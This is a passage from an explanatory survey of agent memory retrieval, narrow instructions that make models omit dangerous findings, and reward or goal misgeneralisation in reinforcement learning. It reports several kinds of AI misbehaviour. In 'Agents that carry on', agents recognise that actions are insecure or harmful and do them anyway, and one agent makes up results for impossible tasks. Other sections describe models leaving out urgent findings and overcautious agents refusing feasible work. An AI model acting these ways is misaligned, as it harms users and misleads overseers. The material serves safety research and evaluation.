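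*E-SENS* (2026) splits a query into wanted and unwanted parts and lowers the score of documents that match the unwanted part, but this can also penalise a good answer that mentions the unwanted thing in passing. BM25, an older method that scores documents by the words they share with the query, failed every exclusion pair in Wu and Zhang's test because the two instructions in each pair used the same words. But in *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026), it was better than two embedding models at telling an original document from a copy edited to contradict it.

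### How agents choose what to remember

An agent's memory is a growing collection of records about its own past. The best-known way of searching one comes from *Generative Agents*, a 2023 paper in which Park and colleagues simulated a small community of characters. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) gives the formula:

score = w₁ · recency + w₂ · importance + w₃ · relevance

Recency decays exponentially with time. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that a language model assigns to the record, and relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the query. The system rescales all three to a common range. The formula resembles the priority map from research on human attention, with importance replacing salience. Only relevance depends on the current goal, and only if the query expresses it. *MEMOIR* (2026) points out that the importance rating is set when the record is written and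 never changes.

The weights therefore decide how strongly the goal acts. Park and colleagues' released program set them all to 1. *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) adapted the formula for coding agents with weights of 0.5 for recency, 2 for importance and 3 for relevance, and built the query from the problem description and the agent's latest state. Here is how the two settings would rank two invented memories for an agent preparing a software release:

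| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 0.5, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old note about a test to run before every release | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Yesterday's server crash in another project | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.55 |

Many current agents use a simpler method. According to the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), the most common baseline ranks memories by similarity alone. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) does this by default, adding memories to the prompt until they fill a fixed number of characters. Another version stores memories as files, which the agent opens or searches by keyword. The agent can then revise its search as its goal becomes clearer, but it must first recognise that there is something to look for. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) has a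 language model read the task instruction and write the query, which takes an extra model call.

Other systems learn which memories have been useful. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) combines similarity with a memory's past success and a bonus for memories that the agent has seldom used. Past success is a form of selection history, so it can also mislead when the goal changes. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) uses one learned value to decide what to store, forget and retrieve. If safety notes didn't help with the training tasks, such a system could discard them before anyone asks about safety.

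### Searching memory by the current goal

Retrieval by similarity works poorly when an agent's history contains many records that look alike. If someone planning a trip asks for "the hotel price", the history may contain a dozen prices for different days and hotels. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent*, tested a system called STITCH that labels each step with the goal at the time (such as "Day 2 itinerary"), the kind of action and the kinds of detail involved. When a question arrives, a language model chooses the labels that an answer should have. The system ranks records by how many of those labels they match and uses similarity only to break ties.

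The test used artificial histories of travel planning and debate, with several goals interleaved. Yang and colleagues scored the answers by F1, where 1 is perfect. On the longest histories, STITCH scored 0.592, and the best of 13 alternatives scored 0.236. Removing the goal label lowered STITCH's score to 0.213, and removing the action label lowered it almost as much. On medium-length histories, the goal label mattered far more than the action label. On short histories, STITCH only slightly outscored a model that read the full history, 0.844 to 0.804.

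This is good evidence that a goal label can help, but the researchers designed both the system and the test, and the longest histories had only 61 questions. On LoCoMo, an existing test of ordinary conversations, STITCH answered 70.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 81.1 per cent for a model that read the full text. A wrong label can also hide evidence by ranking the right record below the cut-off, so the model never reads it. In an analysis of how STITCH chose labels for a question, the most common fault was a label that suited the history but had no support in the question. Labels that were too broad or too narrow were nearly as common.

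*Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the robot's instruction to determine what the memory keeps, and the current subgoal to determine what the robot retrieves from it. Filtering by instruction keeps the memory small, but a later request may depend on something the robot didn't record because it seemed irrelevant to the original instruction.

### When a memory acts as an instruction

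Retrieval can also supply more than the goal requires. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), Dabas, Jeong and colleagues showed that personal preferences in memory can change how an agent does unrelated professional work. In one example, the user likes to skim novels. An agent with this memory may set the validation mode to "quick" when merging a large product catalogue, even though the task calls for "comprehensive".

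The study used 105 scenarios in seven fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each paired a work task with memories of one private trait, such as impatience or thrift. The agent did each task five times with no memories of the user's habits, five times with neutral memories and five times with memories that showed the trait. A fixed rule then counted the critical settings that were worse than without those memories. Drift is the share of settings that worsened with trait memories minus the share with neutral ones.

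All eight models drifted, with trait memories worsening 38 to 83 per cent of the critical settings and neutral memories worsening 5 to 12 per cent. The effect persisted when three widely used memory programs decided what to store and retrieve. These programs often stored a preference as a general rule without its personal context, so the agent could no longer tell that the preference concerned novels.

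These rates do not measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because a language model had revised each scenario over four attempts to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. Dabas and colleagues call this a worst case. To test how much the drift depended on this tailoring, they replaced each task's memories with those from another scenario that had the same trait but no shared wording. Drift fell from 0.742 to 0.632 in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.430 to 0.177 in GPT-5.4. They also scanned 6,062 real tools and flagged 10 per cent as having settings that a personal trait might affect. In a stress test on copies of the tools' specifications, 42 of 50 flagged tools showed drift, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools.

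The researchers looked for the cause in Llama-3.3-70B, whose internal activity they could inspect. When the model chose a critical setting, trait memories drew attention away from the request, the tool's description and the partly written call. Memories that shared words with the setting received the most attention. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced drift from 0.331 to 0.237, so shared wording accounted for a little over a quarter of the effect.

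The remaining drift seems to come from the meaning of the memories. They shifted the model's activity in the same direction as an explicit order to be hasty or thrifty, and pushing the activity back restored the right setting in 49 of 66 cases. A preference from the user's private life had become a goal signal for a task it wasn't meant to apply to.

Telling the model to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones helped only partly. In GPT-5.4, the share of settings that worsened fell from 50 to 33 per cent, still far above the 7 per cent with neutral memories. A separate filter removed every trait memory from the test scenarios, where the private and professional material had nothing in common. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. In one of these cases, the user follows the ethics of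 the philosopher Peter Singer, which is relevant to meal planning because it implies a vegetarian diet. A filter strict enough to stop drift may therefore discard memories the agent needs.

### Checking what retrieval loses

To test whether a retriever follows instructions, a builder can keep the query and the store fixed and retrieve under two real goals and a nonsense instruction, as in the test of several goals on one image. The store should include documents that are on the right topic but don't meet the goal, such as paraphrased questions or reversed relations. Without such documents, a retriever can seem to follow instructions that it ignores.

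The builder should then check how each record that appears under only one goal ranks under the other. If the safety note ranked sixth and k was 5, a larger k will recover it. If it ranked 5,000th, the system needs a separate search for safety or a rule that always includes such notes. A system may still misuse a record after retrieving it. In an example from *Goal-Oriented Reasoning for RAG-based Memory in Conversational Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), systems found the right memory about a shelter but answered with the city, Stamford, instead of the state.

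For an agent that acts through tools, the builder can run the same task with no memories, with neutral memories and with the user's real memories, then compare the settings of each tool call. Testing an outdated memory is also useful, because *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) warns that a customer's old address can lead an agent to confidently take the wrong action.

These comparisons cannot reveal records that the system never stored. To find those, the builder needs a sample of the raw history, including what the storage rule rejected or shortened. Someone who did not write the rule can list questions that would matter under a different goal, such as which repairs caused injuries, and look for the answers first in the raw history and then in the store. If an answer is in the history but missing from the store, the storage rule has to change, because no query or re-ranker can retrieve it.

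## Finding what a narrow instruction makes a system leave out

A model can't use a record that retrieval failed to find. But even with all the relevant material in its context, it can leave out something important because the instruction was about something else. People do this too, and recent tests of AI systems are modeled on human experiments on inattentional blindness.

### People who miss a gorilla

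In the best-known experiment, published by Simons and Chabris in 1999, people counted the passes made by a basketball team in white shirts while someone in a gorilla suit walked through the scene. About half the people counting missed the gorilla, as Shin (2026) recounts in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*.

Expertise does not prevent this. In 2013 Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes the last scan, in which a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists (83 per cent) did not report it. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. The gorilla was probably easier to miss because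 it was dark and the nodules were bright. Earlier experiments had found that people more often overlook unexpected objects that look unlike what they are attending to.

Doctors also miss things that matter to patients. A 2024 review by Hults and colleagues, *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, found five studies of the effect in radiology, and in some of them the unexpected object was a real finding such as a large breast mass. Shin cites another case in which eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked to rule out melanoma.

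A person who fails to report something may still have processed it. In a 2024 study by Nartker, Zhou and Firestone, which Shin also cites, people who had missed an object still showed some sensitivity to its features. Likewise, in the experiments on machines, a system may have processed something that it left out of its report.

### One nodule, three instructions

Shin wrote 64 descriptions of scans, each combining one of eight nodules with one of eight unrelated, dangerous findings. One was a tension pneumothorax, in which air trapped around a lung makes it collapse and puts pressure on the heart. Earlier research on people also used text. In *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), physicians interpreted four written radiology reports, one of which contained either an out-of-place examination finding or a quotation from *Doctor Who*.

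Each model received every description once with each of three instructions. The focused instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The strict one said to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. The open one asked for all clinically significant findings. Two language models then judged whether each response mentioned the dangerous finding.

Shin defines the "inattentional gap" only for items the model reports under the open instruction. If a model reports 60 of 64 findings when asked openly, and 15 of those 60 when asked about the nodule, the gap is 45/60, or 75 per cent. The other four findings do not count because the model may be unable to recognise them.

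A second experiment used chest images with a yellow star or a faint disc added over one lung. The instruction was either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything in the image, "including anything unexpected or artificial". The table gives the share of responses that mentioned the dangerous finding or the star. When asked to describe everything, all four models reported the dangerous finding nearly every time.

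| Model | Finding, focused | Finding, strict | Star, counting ribs | Star, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | 54% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | 50% | 79% |

The models generally did the task they were given. In a repeat of the focused condition, they completed the nodule work-up in 91 per cent of cases. GPT-4o completed it in 88 per cent and left out the dangerous finding in 80 per cent. GPT-4o would have scored well on a test that checked only the work-up.

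The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the focused instruction asked for the status of the vehicle ahead. The models reported 58 to 97 per cent of the other hazards under that instruction, and 8 to 33 per cent under the strict one. Shin attributes the weaker effect to salience, since a child running into the road is hard to ignore. But the task also changed from a detailed work-up to a status report, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of salience.

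### Where the gap begins, and which models avoid it

To find out how narrow a request must be before models leave out the dangerous finding, Shin added zero to three questions about the nodule to a neutral request for a report in 24 of the radiology scenarios. With no added questions, the models mentioned the finding every time. One question reduced this almost to zero. More questions did not lower the rate further, and with three, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered to 88 per cent while the OpenAI models stayed at zero.

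Shin proposes that a narrow question limits how much the model tries to report. Responses averaged 1,770 characters with no added questions, 189 with one and 1,046 with three. This pattern fits Haiku's recovery, but length cannot be the whole explanation because the OpenAI models did not recover. The number of questions and response length also changed together. An experiment that fixed the question and varied the permitted length would separate their effects.

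Three larger models then received the same 24 scenarios. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under the focused or strict instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it at most 9 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83 to 96 per cent of cases, and in one case called it "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore". It mentioned the finding 96 per cent of the time even when the instruction forbade any other finding or safety warning and said that mentioning one would count as failure. The difference between GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 shows that neither greater capability nor step-by-step reasoning is enough to remove the gap. Shin suspects that developers differ in how much weight they give in training to following instructions and to reporting dangers, but did not test this.

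The evidence on GPT-5 is limited because its reasoning often used up the whole output allowance and left an empty response. Only 21 scenarios could be compared for the strict instruction and 9 for the focused one. Newer models have also replaced all three, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products.

### How far to trust the figures

Shin worked alone, built the cases from templates and used language models to judge the responses. The two judges agreed closely, and removing the one that was also a test subject hardly changed the results. A more serious problem is that the judges saw only the first 1,500 characters of each response and could have missed a finding mentioned later. When Shin repeated the focused condition three weeks later with the judges reading full responses, the two OpenAI models mentioned the finding 19 to 20 per cent of the time, up from 8 to 9 per cent. The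 figures for the Claude models may be too low for the same reason. The gap remains large, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

The image experiment has its own weaknesses. The 12 images included two duplicates, an anatomical drawing and a photograph of X-ray equipment. The open instruction also asked about artificial objects, which hinted at the answer, and GPT-4o claimed to see one in 36 per cent of images that had none. But when Shin removed the unsuitable and duplicate images, no model missed an object under the open instruction and then mentioned it while counting ribs. Random variation between responses should have produced some such cases.

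No independent replication of the study appears to exist. The nearest evidence comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on pictures paired with instructions that contained a hidden flaw. An instruction might mention an object that was not in the picture, or ask for something impossible. OpenAI's o3 pointed out the flaw in 31 per cent of cases, but when it was asked a yes-or-no question about that kind of flaw, it answered correctly 83 per cent of the time.

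Part of that rise could come from models favouring "yes" or "no" whatever the question, because every instruction was flawed and so the right answer was the same throughout each category. Some of the smaller models seem to have done this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96 per cent on missing objects, where the answer was always "no", and 3 per cent on contradictions, where it was always "yes". But o3 scored at least 75 per cent in all four categories, so it could evidently detect many problems that it did not mention unless asked. This supports the general pattern in Shin's results, though in Yan and colleagues' test the flaw was in the request itself rather than a separate danger in the material.

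### Is the model only obeying?

The zeros in the table's column for the strict instruction are weak evidence of anything like inattentional blindness. A model told to mention only the nodule is following instructions when it mentions nothing else, so its silence doesn't show what else it noticed.

The focused request is better evidence because asking for a detailed work-up of a nodule does not forbid a warning about a collapsed lung, and few doctors who asked for the work-up would want the warning left out. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists are typically expected to report significant findings that were not the reason for the scan. A model that omits such a finding follows the wording of the request but misses its purpose. The Claude models mentioned the finding about half the time or more, so the wording did not force models to omit it.

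Results with a single added question fall in between. Someone who asks one question about a nodule may well expect a 189-character reply about that nodule. In that case, whether leaving out the pneumothorax is a fault depends on whether anyone else will check the rest of the scan.

Shin answers the objection by pointing out that people also miss the gorilla because of an instruction, so obedience produces the effect in both cases. That is a fair account of the cause, but a model, unlike those people, may have encoded the pneumothorax in full and left it out of its answer. The scan description also stays in the model's context, so a follow-up question can still recover the finding. The omission is equally dangerous for a patient whether or not the model encoded the finding, but the remedy differs. If the model encodes the finding, changing the instruction or the training on what to report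 may be enough. If the narrow instruction weakens the encoding, the finding may be missing from anything the model writes afterward.

### Failing to encode and failing to report

A model that reports a finding under an open instruction may not have encoded it under a narrow one, because a goal can change the encoding itself. This happened in the network built by Salehi and colleagues and in the wrong-prompt test on SteerViT.

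A tester can rule out part of this without any internal measurement by putting the instruction last and checking whether the gap remains. If the scan description comes before the instruction, a left-to-right model encodes the words about the pneumothorax identically under all three instructions, so an omission must arise later, when the model selects information and writes the answer. The same holds for the star in a late-fusion system.

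If the instruction comes first, the tester needs to look inside the model. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect, say, a pneumothorax from the model's internal activity. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes to answer multiple-choice questions about medical images from the activity at the last token of the prompt. With Google's Gemma-4B, the probes were right 79 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57 per cent for the model's own answers. But the probes had learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples and the model had seen none, so some of the difference may come from the probes learning which answers were common. Training the same probes with the images blanked out would show how much of the difference this explains.

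A probe can also find information that a model fails to report even when asked. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026), five models answered questions such as "Is there evidence of pneumothorax on this chest X-ray?" Two, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, detected none of 432 cases, while Lingshu-7B, which is built on the same base as HuatuoGPT, detected 67 per cent. Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 2.6 per cent on these images. Yet a probe could detect pneumothorax from the internal activity of both failing models. Kale and Bajwa attribute the failure partly to a weaker representation and partly to suppression at the output.

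Shin's method would exclude all these cases, because the model did not report the finding when asked openly. That is sensible for measuring the effect of an instruction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the excluded findings are absent from the model. Combining the two methods gives four possibilities for a finding that the narrow response omits:

| Reported when asked openly? | Probe finds it under the narrow instruction? | Likely explanation |
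|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model encoded the finding but left it out |
| Yes | No | The instruction weakened the encoding or changed its form |
| No | Yes | The model holds some information that it does not use in its answer, even when asked |
| No | No | The model probably lacks the information |

The tester would train the probe on runs with the open instruction, using scans with and without the finding, and then apply it to runs with the same scans and the narrow instruction. If the probe fails on those runs, the tester should train a second probe on them, because the information may still be present in a different form. The result in the last row can have causes other than the prompt, such as training that never required the model to keep the information.

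A successful probe does not show that the model could have used what the probe found. To test that, the experimenter can swap activity from the open run into the narrow run. Both methods require access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers cannot use them on the commercial models that Shin tested, but they could run the same 64 scenarios on an open-weight model.

Checking a model's reasoning text is an easier but less reliable way to tell whether it noticed a problem it didn't report. Yan and colleagues asked models to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4o identified the hidden flaw in 41 per cent of its reasoning texts but only 18 per cent of its final answers. In the extra cases, the model had detected the flaw but left it out of its answer. If the reasoning doesn't mention a problem, the model may have missed it or may have noticed it without writing it down.

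### Agents that carry on

An agent that acts on a computer can do more harm than a model that leaves something out of a report. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 tasks that an agent should have questioned or stopped. In one, the agent had to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post, but the file contained a death threat. In another, it had to protect confidential files by giving every user full access to them. In a third, it had to create a 20,000-gigabyte partition on a 54-gigabyte disk.

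On average, the agents showed an intention to go ahead in 80.8 per cent of tasks and fully carried out the unwanted action in 41.3 per cent. The rate of intention ranged from 63.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Two small models completed few of the harmful actions, but only because they were bad at using a computer. Shayegani and colleagues had refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

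Some agents recognised the problem but went ahead. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that giving everyone access to the files was insecure and suggested a safer setting, then typed the insecure command. Claude Sonnet 4 called the huge partition unsafe and unrealistic, but decided to proceed because the user had asked for it. Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step reduced the rate of intention from 84.4 to 44.4 per cent in GPT-4.1 and from 63.3 to 21.1 per cent in Claude Opus 4, but these rates were still too high.

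Later agents still have the problem. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 harmless-sounding tasks that led to phishing sites, deceptive pop-ups, leaks of confidential data and other harm. Most agents caused harm in more than 90 per cent of tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 73.0 per cent. A task counted towards these rates if any of three attempts caused harm, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. For Sonnet, it could be as low as 35 per cent if the attempts were independent.

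Ding and colleagues found that agents mostly refused in the first few steps or not at all, and that signs of danger seldom made them stop once they had started. The rate for Sonnet rose to 92.7 per cent in a system where one model divided the task into subtasks and another carried them out. Each subtask is a narrow instruction, and the model that receives it may be unable to detect that the whole task is harmful. Dividing work among agents can therefore create the problem that Shin studied even when no user asks a narrow question.

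*Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates recognising an obstacle from acting on it. The researchers tested an agent running GPT-5.5 on 64 tasks that could not properly be completed, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. A correct response meant stopping, giving the right reason and not inventing a result. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks but responded correctly in only 26 of those.

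Builders can easily overcorrect. Chen and colleagues automatically searched for better prompts and control programs for the agent, without changing the model. One search on customer-service tasks rewarded only correct stopping. On new tasks, the resulting agent stopped correctly on 8 of 32 impossible tasks, no better than before, and completed only 9 of 32 feasible ones, down from 19. When the search also rewarded completing feasible tasks, the agent still completed 19 and stopped correctly on 10 of the impossible ones, although a difference of two tasks could be chance. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of tasks it should refuse, so the test needs feasible tasks too.

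### What a second reader costs

For reports, Shin tried a remedy that leaves the narrow instruction in place. GPT-4o mini wrote its report on the nodule, and Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the report and the original description, with an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had left out. GPT-4o mini mentioned none of the 24 dangerous findings, and Claude flagged all of them. On 24 similar descriptions without a dangerous finding, Claude raised three false alerts, a rate Shin gives as 0.12.

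At that false-alert rate, most alerts are false when dangerous findings are rare. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans, of which 200 contain a critical finding that nobody asked about, and the first reader reports none of them. If the second reader performs as it did in the test, it recovers all 200 but also raises 0.12 × 9,800 = 1,176 false alerts. About one in seven of the 1,376 alerts is real. If a doctor needs two minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 46 hours, or 14 minutes for every finding recovered. That time may be worth spending to catch a collapsed lung, as long as doctors keep reading the alerts when six out of seven are false.

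The estimate is rough because the test was so small. With three false alerts in 24, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate runs from 2.7 to 32.4 per cent. The table shows what those limits would mean, and what happens if dangerous findings are less common:

| Scans with an unrequested critical finding | False-alert rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
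| 200 in 10,000 | 2.7% | 265 | 43% |
| 200 in 10,000 | 12% | 1,176 | 15% |
| 200 in 10,000 | 32.4% | 3,175 | 6% |
| 50 in 10,000 | 12% | 1,194 | 4% |

The second reader may not recover everything, either. It found 24 out of 24, but that result is compatible with a true rate as low as 86 per cent, and at that rate it would miss 28 of the 200.

One of the three false alerts was for a disagreement with how the report had classified the nodule, and the other two were for normal or stable results that the report had not mentioned. None was for a made-up emergency. A stricter definition of an alert might have prevented all three. But each restriction narrows the second reader's instruction, so the builder would have to check again that it still reports findings outside the definition. Alerts about real but harmless findings would remain, and these can cause patients needless worry and treatment.

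Simpler remedies should be tested first. Shin did not test the simplest, which is to add a sentence such as "also report anything urgent" to the original request. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, telling o3 and GPT-4o to be cautious and to question the request raised the share of flaws they pointed out by about 15 percentage points. Requiring them to ask the user a clarifying question raised it above 94 per cent, but every instruction in that test was flawed, so it did not measure how often the questions would have been unnecessary.

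Shin's second reader also had an easy task in one respect, because it read descriptions that stated the dangerous finding in words. A second reader that looks at the scan itself has to recognise the finding first. When asked directly about pneumothorax, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "no" in all 432 cases, so it could not do that job for this finding. Before relying on a second reader, the builder should measure how often it detects each important finding on its own, using real images with and without that finding.

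## Finding what training on the wrong reward makes a system ignore

If a narrow instruction makes a model leave something out, a different instruction may bring it back, but the wrong reward in training can do more lasting damage. In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent tries out actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that led to a higher total reward. This training often shapes the agent's perception too, because the layers that process its input images change to improve its choice of actions. A feature that never affects the reward can't improve that choice, so training doesn't push the agent to represent it. If someone later corrects the reward, the agent may be unable to perceive what the new reward depends on.

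### When two situations count as one

A state abstraction is a mapping that treats different situations, or states, as the same and so discards what distinguishes them. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out rules for when this is safe. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step.) One rule, Q*-irrelevance, uses the quantity Q*(s, a), which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The abstraction φ may merge two states only if every action has the same optimal value in both:

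φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) only if Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

Walsh, Li and Littman describe five rules for merging states in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. The strictest merges states only if each action gives the same immediate reward and the same chances of reaching each merged state next. The loosest requires only that the states share the same best action. An agent that plans using merged states still finds a policy that is optimal in the original problem under the other four rules, but it may not under the loosest.

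Their example is a small grid in which a state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can waste a move by raising the colour, which carries a larger penalty the higher the colour already is, or by raising the counter, which always carries a penalty of 1. Q*-irrelevance keeps the colour and both positions. A rule that preserves only the best action and its value drops the colour, since colour affects only the penalty for a bad move. The rule that discards the most keeps just the horizontal position, and planning with that alone gives a poor policy. All three rules drop the counter. These guarantees apply only to the reward the designer used to work out the abstraction.

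The same reasoning applies to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such a model has limited capacity and should spend it on what planning needs. Planning relies on the Bellman update, which estimates the value v of a state from the immediate reward r and the estimated value of the next state s′:

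new v(s) = the expected value of r + γ · v(s′)

Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates. Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies the success of several systems, including the game-playing program MuZero. A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that a value-equivalent model can leave out parts of the environment unrelated to the task. For example, a model that never predicts a broken vase can be value equivalent to the real room if no value function in the set depends on whether the vase is broken.

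### A vase on the short route

An invented example shows how this simplification can make a system ignore damage. A robot earns 10 points for crossing a room and loses 1 point per step. The short route takes 3 steps and earns 7 points, while the detour takes 5 steps and earns 5. In half the episodes a vase stands on the short route, and the robot breaks it if it goes that way. Each route earns the same with or without the vase, so Q*-irrelevance allows the two situations to be merged. Even the most cautious of the five rules allows this, because the vase changes neither the robot's rewards nor its movements.

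The owner now adds a cost of 6 for breaking the vase:

| Policy | No vase | Vase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route (the old policy) | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Always take the detour | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take the detour only if there is a vase | 7 | 5 | 6 |

A robot that perceives the vase can follow the third policy and earn 6. A robot that no longer distinguishes the two situations must act the same way in both, and its best option is to always take the detour, which earns 5. Correcting the goal therefore recovers one of the two lost points, and recovering the other requires restoring the robot's perception of the vase. More practice with the same features won't help, because the short route earns 7 on some days and 1 on others, and those features don't predict which.

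How much each correction is worth depends on how common vases are:

| Episodes with a vase | Old policy | Best policy that can't see the vase | Best policy that can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 33.3% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

When vases are rare, correcting the reward alone doesn't change the robot's behavior, because breaking an occasional vase loses less reward than taking the detour every time. A tester who watched the robot keep breaking vases might conclude that it hadn't learned the new penalty, when it actually couldn't tell where the penalty applied. When vases are common, the robot can recover nearly all of the lost reward by always avoiding the short route, so it seems careful even though it still can't see a vase.

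### Damage that nobody listed

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, call this kind of damage a negative side effect. In their example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designer can add a penalty for knocking over vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and no list will cover everything. One proposal is an impact regulariser, which penalises any change to the environment.

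Such a penalty works only if something detects the change. If the designer applies it from the start of training and computes it from a full record of the room, it gives the learner a reason to represent vases. But if someone adds it later and computes it from the features of a robot that represents "vase" and "no vase" identically, a broken vase won't count as a change. The survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) classifies side effects by properties such as severity, frequency and whether the agent can avoid them. The robot could avoid this one by taking two extra steps, but only if it could perceive when they were necessary.

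In the vase example, the reward itself was wrong. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a test by Skalse and colleagues. A stand-in reward is "hackable" if it gives one policy a higher score than another and the true reward reverses that order. The robot's old reward is hackable because it gives 7 to always taking the short route and 5 to always taking the detour, while the corrected reward gives 4 to the short route and 5 to the detour.

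### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can learn to ignore what it should attend to even when its reward is correct. This happens when another cue always accompanies the rewarded thing in training and the agent learns to follow that cue instead. If the agent later meets a situation where the two no longer occur together, and it capably pursues the cue, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent's score on its training reward distinguishes this from training on the wrong reward. An agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly, while the robot still gets the maximum score when it breaks vases.

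*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the standard demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles competently.

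They also compared two parts of the agent that share the same image-processing layers. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through, the agent kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times, although the critic typically gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right rather than to reach the wall that the critic had learned to value.

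The critic's lack of response to the coin is what the theory of abstraction would predict, because a coin that is always by the wall adds no information that the wall doesn't already provide. This doesn't prove that the shared layers failed to encode the coin, since both outputs could have left that information unused. The agent trained with the coin always at the end still missed randomly placed coins somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see coins, which hints that coins had some effect on its behavior.

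A rerun suggests that any such sensitivity is small. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, but a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent by running into it. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and holes. Without that baseline, a score of 59 per cent would seem good. The score also illustrates a gap that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation, which requires a low reward but does not specify how low.

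*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) tests instead whether the agent would change its behaviour if it were guaranteed the coin anyway. The standard agent still heads for the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places stops going to the end when a coin is directly in front of it. This test doesn't depend on a score threshold, but the experimenter must be able to rearrange the environment freely.

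### How many exceptions training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The coin's training positions don't have to cover the whole level. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) scattered the coins over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent could still find them anywhere.

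More recent experiments show that 2 per cent is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of exceptions in three maze games. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. With standard training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games unless at least about 10 per cent of levels were exceptions. In the third game, about 1 per cent was enough.

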